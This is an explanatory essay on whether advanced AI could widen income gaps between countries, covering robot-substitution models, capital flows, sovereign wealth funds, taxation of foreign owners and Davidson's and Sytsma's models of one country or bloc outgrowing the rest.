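In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) model two regions that make the same product with workers, robots (including AI software) and ordinary capital such as buildings. Robots do the same work as people, and ordinary capital makes both more productive. The regions differ only in overall productivity. The advanced region starts with 15 times the developing region's GDP per person, the ratio between the United States and low-income countries, and robots account for 4% of its income.

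Firms use more robots where workers are expensive:

robots per worker, advanced ÷ developing = (wage, advanced ÷ developing)^σ

If wages are ten times as high in the advanced region, it has ten times as many robots per worker when the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers is 1, and a thousand times as many when the elasticity is 3.

Robots then become twice as productive in both regions. Solving the model with these starting values gives the following long-run results:

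| σ | GDP, advanced region | GDP, developing region | New ratio of GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.7% | +4.7% | 15 |
| 2 | +15% | +0.9% | 17 |
| 3 | +39% | +0.15% | 21 |

When σ is 3, the developing region gains almost nothing because it starts with almost no robots to improve. The technology arrives everywhere at once, unlike in the fixed-delay model, but low wages give firms in the developing region little reason to buy it. In the advanced region, workers' share of income falls from 61% to 49%, although their wages rise.

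The evidence on σ is rough. In data for 43 countries in 2010, a 1% higher wage was associated with about 1.65% more industrial robots per manufacturing worker. When Alonso and colleagues looked at changes over time instead, their estimate was about 3, but it fell to slightly above 1 if they included Iran, Argentina and Greece, where wages had fallen sharply. High-wage countries also differ from low-wage ones in many other ways that could affect robot use, such as their industries and power supplies. And moderate wages don't keep robots out, since middle-income countries raised their share of the world's industrial robots from about 5% in 2010 to almost 24% in 2016, mostly because of China.

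### What happens on the way

Capital mobility has a large effect on the regions' transition in this model, but not on their long-run GDP. As robots improve, demand for them and for buildings to put them in rises sharply in the advanced region. Interest rates rise, and savers in the developing region lend abroad instead of investing at home. If σ is 3, the developing region's capital stock shrinks and its GDP falls for a time. Wages fall in both regions at first, but they fall further and recover more slowly in the developing region.

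The developing region's people nevertheless end up consuming more than they produce, because they collect interest on what they lent. Closing the border to capital would protect the region from most of the disruption, but the region would lose almost all of its long-run gain in consumption.

That helps savers but hurts workers who have no savings. In Alonso and colleagues' model, one household in each region does all the work and owns all the assets, so the gain and the loss fall on the same household. In actual poor countries, the people who can invest abroad are mostly not the people whose wages fall.

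Doubling robot productivity is a modest change compared with AGI. If robots keep improving and σ is 3, the same equations imply that labour stops limiting growth in the advanced region once robots are about four times as productive as at the start, and in the developing region once they are about 55 times as productive. If robot productivity doubled every three years, the developing region would reach that point about 11 years after the advanced one, close to the ten-year delay that Latham-Proença assumes.

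But this is only true if each region invests its savings at home. If capital moves freely, the developing region never reaches that point, because a fully automated factory always earns more in the more productive region. This result depends on two assumptions that may well be wrong: that the developing region never closes its productivity gap, and that the advanced region never runs out of places to build.

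Capital flowing to the leader could also slow the leader down. *The Global Financial Resource Curse* (Benigno, Fornaro and Wolf, 2025) presents a model in which money from developing countries raises American demand for things that can't be traded internationally, perhaps housing or restaurant meals. Activity moves into those businesses and away from export industries, where profits fall and firms cut back on innovation. American innovation sets the world's technological frontier in the model, so productivity grows more slowly everywhere. This seems less likely in an AGI boom if the money pays for chips, robots and power stations. It could still happen if Americans borrowed against their future wealth to spend more now.

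### Which work the machines replace

In Alonso and colleagues' basic model, the developing region gains little but doesn't lose in the long run. When they add a second product and two kinds of worker, the region's GDP can end up permanently lower. The region has more unskilled workers, so it specialises in the product that needs them. The price of that product then falls because robots replace unskilled workers more easily than skilled ones.

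Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that AI could reverse the gains developing countries have made from half a century of integration into the world economy. They argue that the new technologies tend to reduce the need for labour and natural resources, the main things many poor countries sell. They also expect winner-takes-all markets, in which most of the profit goes to a few leading firms, to favour rich countries. Poor countries could lose income in these ways even if no capital moved. For example, a copper mine that stays in local hands still loses income if AI designs products that use less copper.

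The results could be better for poor countries if AI mainly replaced skilled workers. Daniel Björkegren makes a version of this argument in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* (2026). Fewer than 10% of workers in low- and middle-income countries do skilled knowledge work, compared with 41% in high-income countries. As long as AI needs skilled people to direct it, rich countries gain more because they have more of them. If AI could do whole jobs, it would supply the skilled work that poor countries are short of. A shopkeeper with little schooling, for example, could ask it for a complete marketing strategy.

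By the logic of the two-product model, this should also turn the terms of trade in their favour, since products that need skilled labour would get cheaper. But Björkegren doubts that poor economies, as they are now, could use much extra intelligence. Millions of data scientists would do little for small farms, which mainly have other problems, and AI can't easily work with shops and clinics that don't keep digital records. The advantage would also be temporary if robots later replaced unskilled workers too.

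### Capital can also flow the other way

Cerutti and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about divergence without assuming that robots are close substitutes for workers. In their IMF simulations, AI raises productivity by an amount that depends on a country's mix of jobs, its readiness to use AI and its access to it. Up to 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries.

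After a decade, world GDP is nearly 4% higher and American GDP 5.6% higher in the high-growth scenario. In the low-growth scenario, the gains are 1.3% and 1.9%. When poorer countries have limited access to AI, the American gain is more than three times that of low-income countries. These effects are much smaller than those AGI might have, since a 5.6% gain over ten years adds only about half a percentage point to annual growth.

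The simulations also suggest that capital need not flow from poorer countries to richer ones. AI raises productivity a lot in services such as education and healthcare, which countries mostly don't trade. As these services get cheaper in rich countries, those countries' currencies lose value and their exports become more competitive. Their current accounts, which measure net lending to the rest of the world, could then improve even as they invest more in AI, so they would draw in less foreign capital or send more abroad.

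The two models differ in what AI does first. If it makes new machines extremely profitable, the leader borrows from abroad to build them. If it mainly makes existing services cheaper, the leader needs less foreign money. An AGI boom might begin with cheaper services, as AI does office work, and continue with profitable new machines, such as robots and power stations.

Trade spreads some of the gains from AI, since countries that are slow to adopt it can still benefit from cheaper imports. *AI Meets Trade* (2026) estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person in OECD and G20 countries over the next decade.

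### Machines at home or shares abroad

Proenca argues that machines will drive growth and make their owners rich, so poor countries should do everything they can to accumulate machines. Proenca suggests finding out what obstacles a country's firms face when they try to invest in new technology, and using policy to remove each one. Tadepalli thinks the most important obstacle is money, since the machines have to come from rich countries.

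Another proposal is for poor countries to create sovereign wealth funds, or state-owned investment funds, to buy shares in the leading AI companies. In Alonso and colleagues' model, the developing region gets most of its benefit from owning assets abroad, while better robots at home add almost nothing to its output.

Proenca argues against relying on state funds that invest in AI abroad. The case for having the machines at home rests on a feedback loop that Alonso and colleagues leave out, in which investment improves technology, which raises incomes, which pay for more investment. Foreign shares produce income, but local firms learn nothing from them. In Proenca's worst case, a country's richest people profit greatly from AI investments abroad while most of the population stays in badly paid, low-tech work. A state fund could share its income more widely, but the country would still not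 be learning to produce more.

Shares have other drawbacks. Their prices already reflect the profits that buyers expect, so a fund earns unusually high returns only if the boom is bigger than the market expected. Poor countries also have little to invest. If a fund put in $100 per person and earned 20% a year, it would have about $1,540 per person after 15 years, or just over a third of today's average income in developing countries outside China. A foreign government could also freeze the shares in a dispute.

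The best argument for a fund is that it works as insurance. It pays most when the leader pulls furthest ahead, which is also when the follower's industries are likely to struggle. That justifies a modest fund, but it doesn't address Proenca's point about learning.

Buying machines helps a country less when interest rates are high. In the factory example, a local firm that borrowed at 10% kept $350 million of the profit, but one that borrowed at 17% kept nothing. Proenca expects uphill capital flows to raise the interest rates that poor countries pay. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) warns that governments already have too much debt for costly AI industrial policies. It recommends better governance and conditions in which businesses can use AI productively. This advice may be compatible with Proenca's approach,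 because some of the obstacles that firms face, such as slow customs or bad regulation, cost little to remove.

### Taxing foreign owners

A country can keep more of the income from foreign-owned machines by taxing it, but too high a tax will send investors elsewhere. In the example at the start, a follower that has fixed its grid and ports offers investors a return of 51%, compared with 45% in the leader. It can take up to 6 of those 51 points, or 12% of profits, before investors would rather build in the leader. If the leader taxes profits made at home at 20%, the return there falls to 36% after tax, and the follower can tax profits at up to 29%. This assumes that the leader doesn't also tax what its companies earn abroad.

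The follower can therefore tax away only the advantage it offers over other countries. A country with an exceptional hydropower site can charge a lot, while one that competes with fifty similar countries can charge very little unless they agree on a minimum rate. Once a factory is built, its owner can't move it, so the government could raise the tax, but later investors would then demand a higher return or stay away.

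Taxing AI that runs in another country is harder. Leicht points out that the tax base that grows with AI revenue is American. A follower can tax its own firms' purchases of AI services, but if the foreign supplier has plenty of other customers, the local buyers will end up paying most of the tax.

### What competition among AI suppliers would change

When a country pays for foreign AI, the payment is an import and does not count toward its GDP. If German factories run on American AI, as in an example from Forethought, German GDP includes only the value left after paying the fee. Suppose a firm in the follower country uses foreign AI to do work worth $100. If the AI costs $90, the follower's GDP rises by $10, and if it costs $20, GDP rises by $80. Comparing the follower's GDP with its GNI would not show how much it paid for the AI, because both exclude the payment.

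The price depends on competition. If several companies sell similar models, each has to charge close to what it costs to run them, and most of the benefit goes to the users. Open-weight models limit prices further, because customers who can manage with a slightly older model have a cheap alternative. Björkegren recommends having several suppliers of both models and data centres, to lower prices and reduce the risk of depending on one. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* advises countries to make sure their systems work with more than one provider. If countries succeed in this, having all the winning AI companies in rich countries may matter much less than Korinek and Stiglitz fear.

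Buyers don't benefit from competition among suppliers that won't sell to them. Leicht argues that American companies and their government have reasons to put American customers first, including fear of misuse and a possible shortage of computing power. When Anthropic announced a limited release of its Claude Mythos 5 model in April 2026, the first list of approved users included no firms or governments outside the United States.

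A shortage of computing would also keep AI prices high for everyone else. If customers want more AI than the world's chips can run, the price rises until some of them stop buying, and the owners of chips and data centres collect the extra revenue. More competition between models would not lower the price until someone built more chips.

Even perfect competition would leave most of the income in a fully automated economy with the owners of machines. Competition can remove the extra profit a company makes from being the only seller of a robot, but not the ordinary return from owning the robot, which is nearly all the income when machines do all the work. A follower country that bought AI cheaply would still have a low income if foreigners owned most of its machines and it could not tax them.

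## The argument that one country could outgrow the rest

Foreign ownership lets a leading country collect income from output that other countries produce. In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson considers a more extreme outcome, in which one country produces nearly all of the world's output itself. Such a country might be able to dominate the others without attacking them or breaking international norms. Davidson describes the essay as speculative and tentative.

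### The basic argument

The argument begins in a simplified world and has four premises:

1. Once AGI and robots can do all work, a country can turn its output into more workers. Larger economies therefore grow faster, and each economy's growth speeds up as it expands.
2. All countries follow the same path and differ only in how far along it they are.
3. Each country grows from its own resources, without trading or copying.
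4. Growth eventually becomes very fast, with output doubling every couple of years or sooner.

If all four hold, whichever economy starts out largest ends up with nearly all of world output. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant that is the same everywhere. In this equation a country's growth rate is always k × Y, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Y is total output, so a large poor country would outgrow a small rich one.

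Suppose the leader starts with an output of 60 and grows at 3%, which makes k 0.0005. The follower starts with 40 and grows at 2%.

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth | Follower's output | Follower's growth | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3% | 40 | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 4.3% | 50 | 2.5% | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 7.5% | 67 | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 30% | 100 | 5% | 86% |
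| 33 | 6,000 | 300% | 118 | 5.9% | 98% |

The two countries' shares of output hardly change for twenty years, and then the follower's share falls almost to zero. Yet the follower always trails the leader by exactly 16 years and 8 months, the time it takes to reach the leader's starting output of 60. This is another fixed delay that greatly reduces the follower's share when growth speeds up.

Four months after year 33, the denominator reaches zero and the equation gives the leader infinite output. No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must stop applying by then. Well before that, energy supplies, material supplies and the time machines take to build more machines would limit growth.

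The final shares therefore depend on how fast growth gets before it levels off. Forethought gives the example of a leader that is 50% larger than the follower, which puts it 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If the 14 years never change, the result depends on how quickly output eventually doubles:

| Output eventually doubles every... | Leader's output ÷ follower's | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years (today's 3%) | 1.5 | 60% |
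| 9 years | 2.9 | 75% |
| 4 years | 11 | 92% |
| 2 years | 128 | 99.2% |

Davidson thinks that AI workers and physical infrastructure could both eventually double in a matter of weeks.

### Would growth really accelerate?

Full automation alone isn't enough for this argument, because the simple Y = qK economy grows at a steady rate, whatever the country's size. For growth to speed up, a larger economy must also produce better technology.

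One country might outgrow the rest if AI can do people's work. In the usual models of research, doubling every input, including research, more than doubles output, as in Romer's disk-drive example. Today this extra output can't keep speeding up growth, because a country can't use it to make more people. If AI can do the work, the country can use its output to add more AI, and *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review, finds that these models then generally predict accelerating growth.

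The main force against accelerating growth is that ideas get harder to find. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out when growth accelerates despite this. In their model, better technology in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if these two feedback loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to research.

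For example, suppose that doubling the quality of AI software lets the same chips do twice as much research, but the next doubling takes three times as much research as the last. With the same number of chips, the next doubling takes one and a half times as long, so progress slows down. If higher output has meanwhile paid for twice as many chips, research has quadrupled, and the next doubling takes only three-quarters as long. In this example, neither loop is strong enough to speed up progress by itself, but the two together are.

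In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other fields leads within six years to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

It is still unclear whether the real economy meets the condition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimating the condition, with the economic loop included, as work still to be done. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the standard models' assumption that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful parts and combine the results. According to the article, a technological explosion is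 still probable, but the usual evidence for it is less convincing.

This matters even more for the gap between countries than for growth itself. If extra researchers add little, a larger economy has less of an advantage. Suppose growth rises only with the square root of output. The leader in the first example then takes 60 years to grow 100-fold instead of 33, and its share at that point is 91% instead of 98%. The condition also doesn't determine who benefits, because both loops could be very strong and still favour no country if the ideas and the money crossed borders freely.

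### Trade and the 50% threshold

Countries that trade freely work more like one large economy than like several separate ones. Davidson accepts this objection and concludes that larger trading blocs, not larger countries, would grow faster.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading and other countries kept trading with each other, they would together form the larger economy. Under the equation, if their output initially grew at 3% a year, U.S. output would grow at only 1%. The U.S. share of world output would fall from 25% to about 0.5% by year 33.

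So a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others on its own. Davidson doubts that the United States could raise its share from a quarter to a half through clever trade deals, and a century of trade hasn't given it a majority. A country whose share would dwindle to almost nothing on its own can't demand much, and the natural deal leaves everyone's share unchanged.

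A bloc of countries might already produce more than half of world output. Forethought puts the United States at about 25%, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. These shares add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if Canada left. The bloc's share is also smaller when output is adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries.

A bloc with a narrow majority also takes much longer to become dominant. In the equation, a leader that starts with 60% of world output has to grow about 200-fold before it produces 99%, while a bloc that starts with 50.5% has to grow almost 5,000-fold. That leaves much more time for physical limits to take effect.

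### Could the United States reach half?

Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly take the United States past the threshold. The evidence is that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. A similar rise would put the United States at about 70%.

The factor of eight applies to the ratio of a country's output to everyone else's. It can't apply to the country's share of world output, because eight times the American share of 25% is 200%. The American ratio is 1 to 3, and multiplying it by eight gives 8 to 3, or 73% of world output (8/11). China, which Davidson puts at 20% of world output, has a ratio of 1 to 4, so its share would rise to two-thirds.

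Odds are a sensible choice because they show how much faster a country has grown than the rest of the world. But Britain took 400 years, so its growth lead averaged only about half a percentage point a year. To do the same in 20 years, the United States would have to sustain a lead of about ten points. The comparison also uses the most successful case available.

The United States could come to produce most of the world's output only if growth were extremely fast or its rivals were unusually slow to catch up. To reach half, its output would have to triple relative to the rest of the world's. In the fixed-delay formula, if AGI added 16 percentage points to growth, the rest of the world would have to trail by nearly seven years. That is plausible for many poor countries, but China, the European Union and Japan produce about half of the output outside the United States, and the best Chinese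 models are only months behind. If AGI let output double every year, a delay of about 20 months would be enough.

### No country is self-sufficient

An economy needs many kinds of goods, and no country makes them all. For example, different countries perform different essential steps in making chips. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML has learned about building the machines that print chips.

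Góes and Bekkers estimated that splitting the world into two blocs would cost each region at most about 12% of its income. Davidson considers a much bigger loss, in which output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, so it could still outgrow the rest. Since its rivals would know this, it might negotiate a deal that spared everyone the loss and still let it pull ahead. It could also reduce its dependence gradually, so that its output never fell.

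Davidson adds that a few weeks of slower growth would be a small sacrifice for dominance if output were doubling every week. That is true, but the sacrifice would be much larger if the leader broke away while growth was slower. In the equation, the growth rate is proportional to output, so when output falls to a third, the growth rate does too. Getting back to the old level takes 2 ÷ g years, where g is the growth rate before the break. That is 67 years if the leader was growing at 3%, about seven years at 30%, and two years at 100%. Waiting for faster growth shortens the recovery but gives rivals longer to learn from the leader.

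The losses might not be equal either. Suppose a leader produces 60% of world output, then its output falls to a third of its former level while everyone else's falls only to half. Each side then produces 20% of the original world output, so the leader has lost its majority.

### Adding diffusion to the equation

Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously than any other objection. The essay doesn't include this in its equation, but a small change shows what it would do. As an illustration, suppose each country also grows from a fraction ψ of the other's output, much as ψ earlier measured how much foreign knowledge researchers could use:

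leader's growth = k × (Y_L + ψY_F)

follower's growth = k × (Y_F + ψY_L)

Subtracting one from the other gives the growth lead:

leader's growth − follower's growth = k × (1 − ψ) × (Y_L − Y_F)

If ψ is 0, this is Davidson's original case. If ψ is 1, the two countries grow at the same rate however unequal they are. For anything in between, the leader keeps pulling ahead, but more slowly. Starting again from 60 and 40, the leader's share changes as follows:

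| ψ | Share after the leader's output has grown 100-fold | After 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 99.98% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 97% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 79% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 66% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |

Only full spillovers stop the divergence completely. But when ψ is 0.9, the leader gains just six percentage points while its output grows 10,000-fold, and growth might well reach its physical limits before the gap matters much. A leader that wants to outgrow the world therefore has to keep much of its technology from spreading, though small spillovers do it little harm.

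Today's economies behave as if ψ were close to 1. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's but doesn't grow eight times as fast. Either ideas already cross borders very easily, or an economy's size has little effect on its growth rate as long as human labour limits growth. If the second explanation is right, AGI could change the pattern.

The illustration understates how fast followers can grow. Even when ψ is 1, the follower only keeps pace with the leader, whereas real followers such as Japan and China have grown faster than the leader. The illustration may also overstate followers' growth in some cases, since ψ could fall if the leader's technology became too advanced for the follower to understand.

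### Could a leader block diffusion, and would it?

Technology leaks in many ways. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing power per question. Forethought argues that this alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on the outputs of the models they rent, spies and hackers are hard to stop, and it seems unrealistic to keep every robot or chip away from foreigners who want to reverse-engineer one.

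Most technology would leak through ordinary business. Suppose an American company sells robots to a German one at a profit of $40 million, and German engineers learn enough from them to start building their own. Both companies gain from the deal, and the American seller has little reason to care that the United States has lost some of its lead. To stop this, the US government would have to ban such sales or make foreigners pay for what they learned as well as for the robots. A ban would make the country poorer, at least at first, while raising its share of future world output. It would also lead some foreign customers to buy from Chinese AI companies instead.

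Davidson's best argument against an American takeover of world output is that most of the physical inputs AI needs to produce goods are outside the United States. These include factories, machines, materials and, for a while, human labor. An American AI system might show workers in a German factory how to build robots with their existing equipment, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. The same would happen in many other countries, so most of the new production could start abroad and stay there.

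This could keep the United States below half of world output even if it guarded its AI perfectly. It is less informative about who gets rich, which would again depend on how many companies competed to supply the AI. Davidson leaves open the possibility that American companies could also buy up foreign factories over time, or instruct their AI systems not to help anyone copy American products.

It is uncertain whether a government would try. Davidson points out that shutting other democracies out of trade, and making everyone poorer by doing so, would offend many Americans. A small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI systems might not object. Davidson thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending today's controls on AI chips. Overall, Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow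 the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

### Would copying keep up with invention?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, disagreed in the comments on the Forethought essay. If AI sped up the leader's progress 100-fold, but foreign engineers still needed a year to take a new product apart and make their own version, the product would be a century of normal progress out of date by the time they finished. If normal progress is 2% a year, that is a sevenfold gap. Kokotajlo also expects fewer leaks, because AI systems in a data centre would hold the secrets that human employees hold now.

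Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, since a copier starts with more clues. But he was imagining a follower with AI nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo was imagining one with human engineers. Kokotajlo agreed that a follower with equally good AI could copy almost 100 times as fast, but doubted that any follower would have such AI in time.

The argument about secrecy goes back to Kokotajlo (2019), who proposed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a leading AI project could stay ahead by keeping its discoveries secret. Britain failed to keep its industrial technology at home, but a single project leaks much less than a whole economy. Even with spies inside the American atomic bomb project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

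Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that the 2019 essay had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival gains 100 new ideas a year, so the lead is one year. If public research then speeds up so that the rival gains 1,000 a year, and the leader's secret stock only doubles to 200, the lead shrinks to about ten weeks. A leader keeps its lead in time only if it produces most of the progress itself. A short lead could still be valuable when everything moves quickly, but after this correction a long one looks much less likely when many projects share their work.

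By the end of the exchange, Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about how long the leader would have. Davidson conceded that a six-month lead could be a huge advantage while AI was rapidly improving itself, comparable to having 1,000 times as many researchers who thought four times as fast. A German firm using AI that was six months old might then copy too slowly to matter. But he argued that software progress would eventually slow, and the follower would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If building factories and robots took many more years, the follower would still have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial booms to overlap, so that the leader would be far ahead in industry before anyone else had comparable AI.

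If the United States has a quarter of the world's machines and buildings, it must triple its stock to match everyone else's, even if the others build nothing. That takes about 1.6 doublings, so with a six-month lead, the stock would have to double in less than four months. Davidson estimated that doubling would take about a year just after AGI, which would require a lead of about 19 months. Davidson later thought faster doubling more plausible, because the leader's AI would have improved well beyond AGI by the time construction began in earnest.

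A single company would find it even harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Starting with $1 trillion of physical capital and a nine-month lead, it would have to double its capital every month to overtake a world stock of about $400 trillion. Davidson considers this possible but unlikely.

Existing companies could also slow the leader down. ASML has skills and equipment that any AI company would want, and it could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI would get around this, perhaps by hiring away ASML's staff or buying from its suppliers. Davidson thought replacing ASML would take many months, even with much better AI, because its factories contain years of its suppliers' output. That delay alone could use up a six-month lead.

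### The danger of setting a precedent

Breaking away might also be a bad idea for those who do it. Suppose 100 people each control an equal part of the economy. If 51 of them can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the other 25. People who expected this might refuse to join the original 51.

Forethought replies that the members of a bloc might accept the risk of another split, or use new technology to make promises they couldn't break. They might also share an ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, that would give no smaller group among them a reason to split off again. And if a single country outgrew the rest, its government could stop half of its economy from leaving.

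The reply about government is convincing, but it applies only to a country that already has a majority, and no country has one. The worry is serious for the American-led bloc. The United States accounts for 25 of the bloc's 50.5 percentage points, so a slight gain on its allies would give it a majority within the bloc. It could then outgrow them, as they had helped it outgrow everyone else. The allies would be wise to ask for guarantees before joining.

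### Claiming resources that nobody owns

A country could also dominate by taking resources that no one owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of the rest could produce far more than the whole world does now.

Claiming resources while ahead could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the United States reached 90% of world output and technology then stopped improving because there was nothing left to discover. Other countries would eventually learn everything the United States knew, and its share would fall. But if it had claimed 90% of the solar system's energy while it was ahead, the others would have the same technology but only a tenth of the energy, and the American share would stay at 90%.

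In that example, the leader takes resources only in proportion to its output, which preserves its lead without enlarging it. The lead would grow if being first mattered so much that a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the resources. Forethought considers this plausible but doesn't try to settle the question. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, though a dominant country might ignore it. Rivals that expected to lose their share permanently would have a strong reason to resist early, and several of them have nuclear weapons.

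## When feedback in the leading economy outruns diffusion

Davidson argues that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. But a smaller lead could also grow by itself if each of the leader's advantages produced another. Better AI gets more use, heavier use improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more chips. Diffusion shrinks the lead, so the lead grows only if this feedback is stronger than diffusion.

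*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models this contest between two blocs of countries. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback makes its lead widen by itself and the follower's policies can't restore the balance in time to matter. A leader only 10% richer than the follower can meet this definition, while one ten times as rich does not if the gap is closing. The term is purely economic, and Sytsma leaves open whether such a leader could dominate others politically or by force.

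### Three gaps that feed one another

The model tracks three log gaps between leader and follower: x in the quality of technology, z in deployment (how much work AI does across the economy), and h in hardware, such as chips, data centres and power. If capital moves quickly to wherever it is productive, the log gap in income, y, is x + z, so a leader with technology 1.5 times as good and twice as much effective labour is three times as rich.

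Hardware limits how much AI a country can run. If the leader wants a bigger deployment gap than its hardware gap allows, hardware is scarce and the income gap is only x + h. The gaps change as follows:

change in x per year = φ + (λx × x) + β × (z or h, whichever is smaller)

change in z per year = ξ + (λz × z) + (ρ × x) − τ × (z − h, if hardware is scarce)

change in h per year = ψ + (λh × h) + (μ × y)

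Here λx, λz and λh are each a single symbol.

| Parameter | Meaning | Range Sytsma simulates |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| λx | Effect of a technology gap on its own growth: negative if copying shrinks it, positive if better AI speeds up the invention of still better AI | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast a deployment gap shrinks by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
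| λh | How fast a hardware gap shrinks by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much a country's technology improves from using AI | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A λx of −0.14, for example, would halve a technology gap in five years if nothing else affected it. Sytsma chose the range for μ to represent annual spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3% to 10% of GDP.

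In the model, each AI agent supplies as much effective labour as 1 to 16 people, and capital earns 30% of income. In a version where capital moves slowly, it wears out at 7–12% a year, and the income gap lags behind the gaps in technology and deployment.

### When a lead fades

Once the head start is over, φ, ξ and ψ drop out. Suppose hardware is plentiful and the technology gap is 1. Better technology then adds ρ to the deployment gap each year, and the deployment gap stops growing when it loses the same amount by itself, which happens at z = ρ ÷ (−λz). Learning from that extra deployment adds β times as much to the technology gap each year, while copying removes −λx. The lead fades if copying removes more than learning adds:

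−λx > βρ ÷ (−λz), which is the same as λxλz > βρ

The combined feedback of each gap on itself, λx + λz, must also be negative. Otherwise λx and λz could both be positive and satisfy the inequality while both gaps grew without bound. Sytsma always makes λz negative, so the lead widens whenever λx is positive.

When hardware is scarce, the feedback runs through income. Better technology makes the leader richer, the leader buys more hardware, and the hardware lets it run more AI and learn more. Extra hardware also raises income directly, which pays for more hardware, so the hardware gap shrinks by itself at the slower rate λh + μ. The same reasoning gives

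λx(λh + μ) > βμ

and λx + λh + μ must be below zero. Scarce hardware therefore doesn't guarantee that the follower catches up. If the leader reinvests enough of its income, the shortage protects its lead, because the follower can't afford to build as much. Slow-moving capital delays the widening of the income gap but doesn't stop it.

Sytsma gives four sets of example values, and the inequalities are easy to check by hand:

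| Example | Plentiful hardware: λxλz against βρ | Scarce hardware: λx(λh + μ) against βμ |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall (AI progress stalls) | 0.0625 > 0.005, fades | 0.06 > 0.0005, fades |
| Stable gap | 0.0225 < 0.08, widens | 0.015 > 0.01, fades |
| Flywheel (strong learning from use) | 0.04 < 0.81, widens | 0.02 < 0.09, widens |
| Intelligence explosion (AI improves itself) | −0.01 < 0.01, widens | 0.005 < 0.015, widens |

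In the "stable gap" example, only the hardware shortage stops the lead from growing. If hardware were plentiful, the log gap would grow by about 13% a year. Because hardware is scarce, the gap shrinks, but so slowly that it takes about 32 years to halve, which is why it looks stable over Sytsma's 20-year horizon. The leader would pull away with only a small rise in μ, from 0.05 to just above 0.064, which is roughly an increase in spending on AI infrastructure from 5% to 6.5% of GDP. A method of running the same AI on far fewer chips could have a similar effect by ending the shortage.

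In the flywheel example, copying removes a fifth of the technology gap each year, but the lead still widens. With scarce hardware, the log gap doubles about every four and a half years. Doubling the log gap squares the ratio, so a leader that starts twice as rich as the follower becomes 4 times as rich, then 16, then 256, in under 14 years. The intelligence explosion example uses a μ of 0.15, which is above the range Sytsma simulates, but its lead would also widen at 0.1.

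### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the right values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each parameter evenly from its range and independently of the others. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. At the top of the range, a 24-month head start is enough to make the leader's technology about seven times as good as the follower's. Sytsma counted how many runs converged and how many reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years:

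| Head start | Converge, fast capital | Converge, slow capital | Reach 100-fold, fast capital | Reach 100-fold, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

Starting from equal incomes, the leader would have to outgrow the follower by about 26 percentage points a year for two decades to open a 100-fold gap. If it then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, that spending would be ten times the follower's entire output.

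A longer head start makes this outcome more common but hardly affects the share of runs that converge. In these equations, whether a gap widens does not depend on its size. A longer head start only gives the feedback a larger initial gap to amplify.

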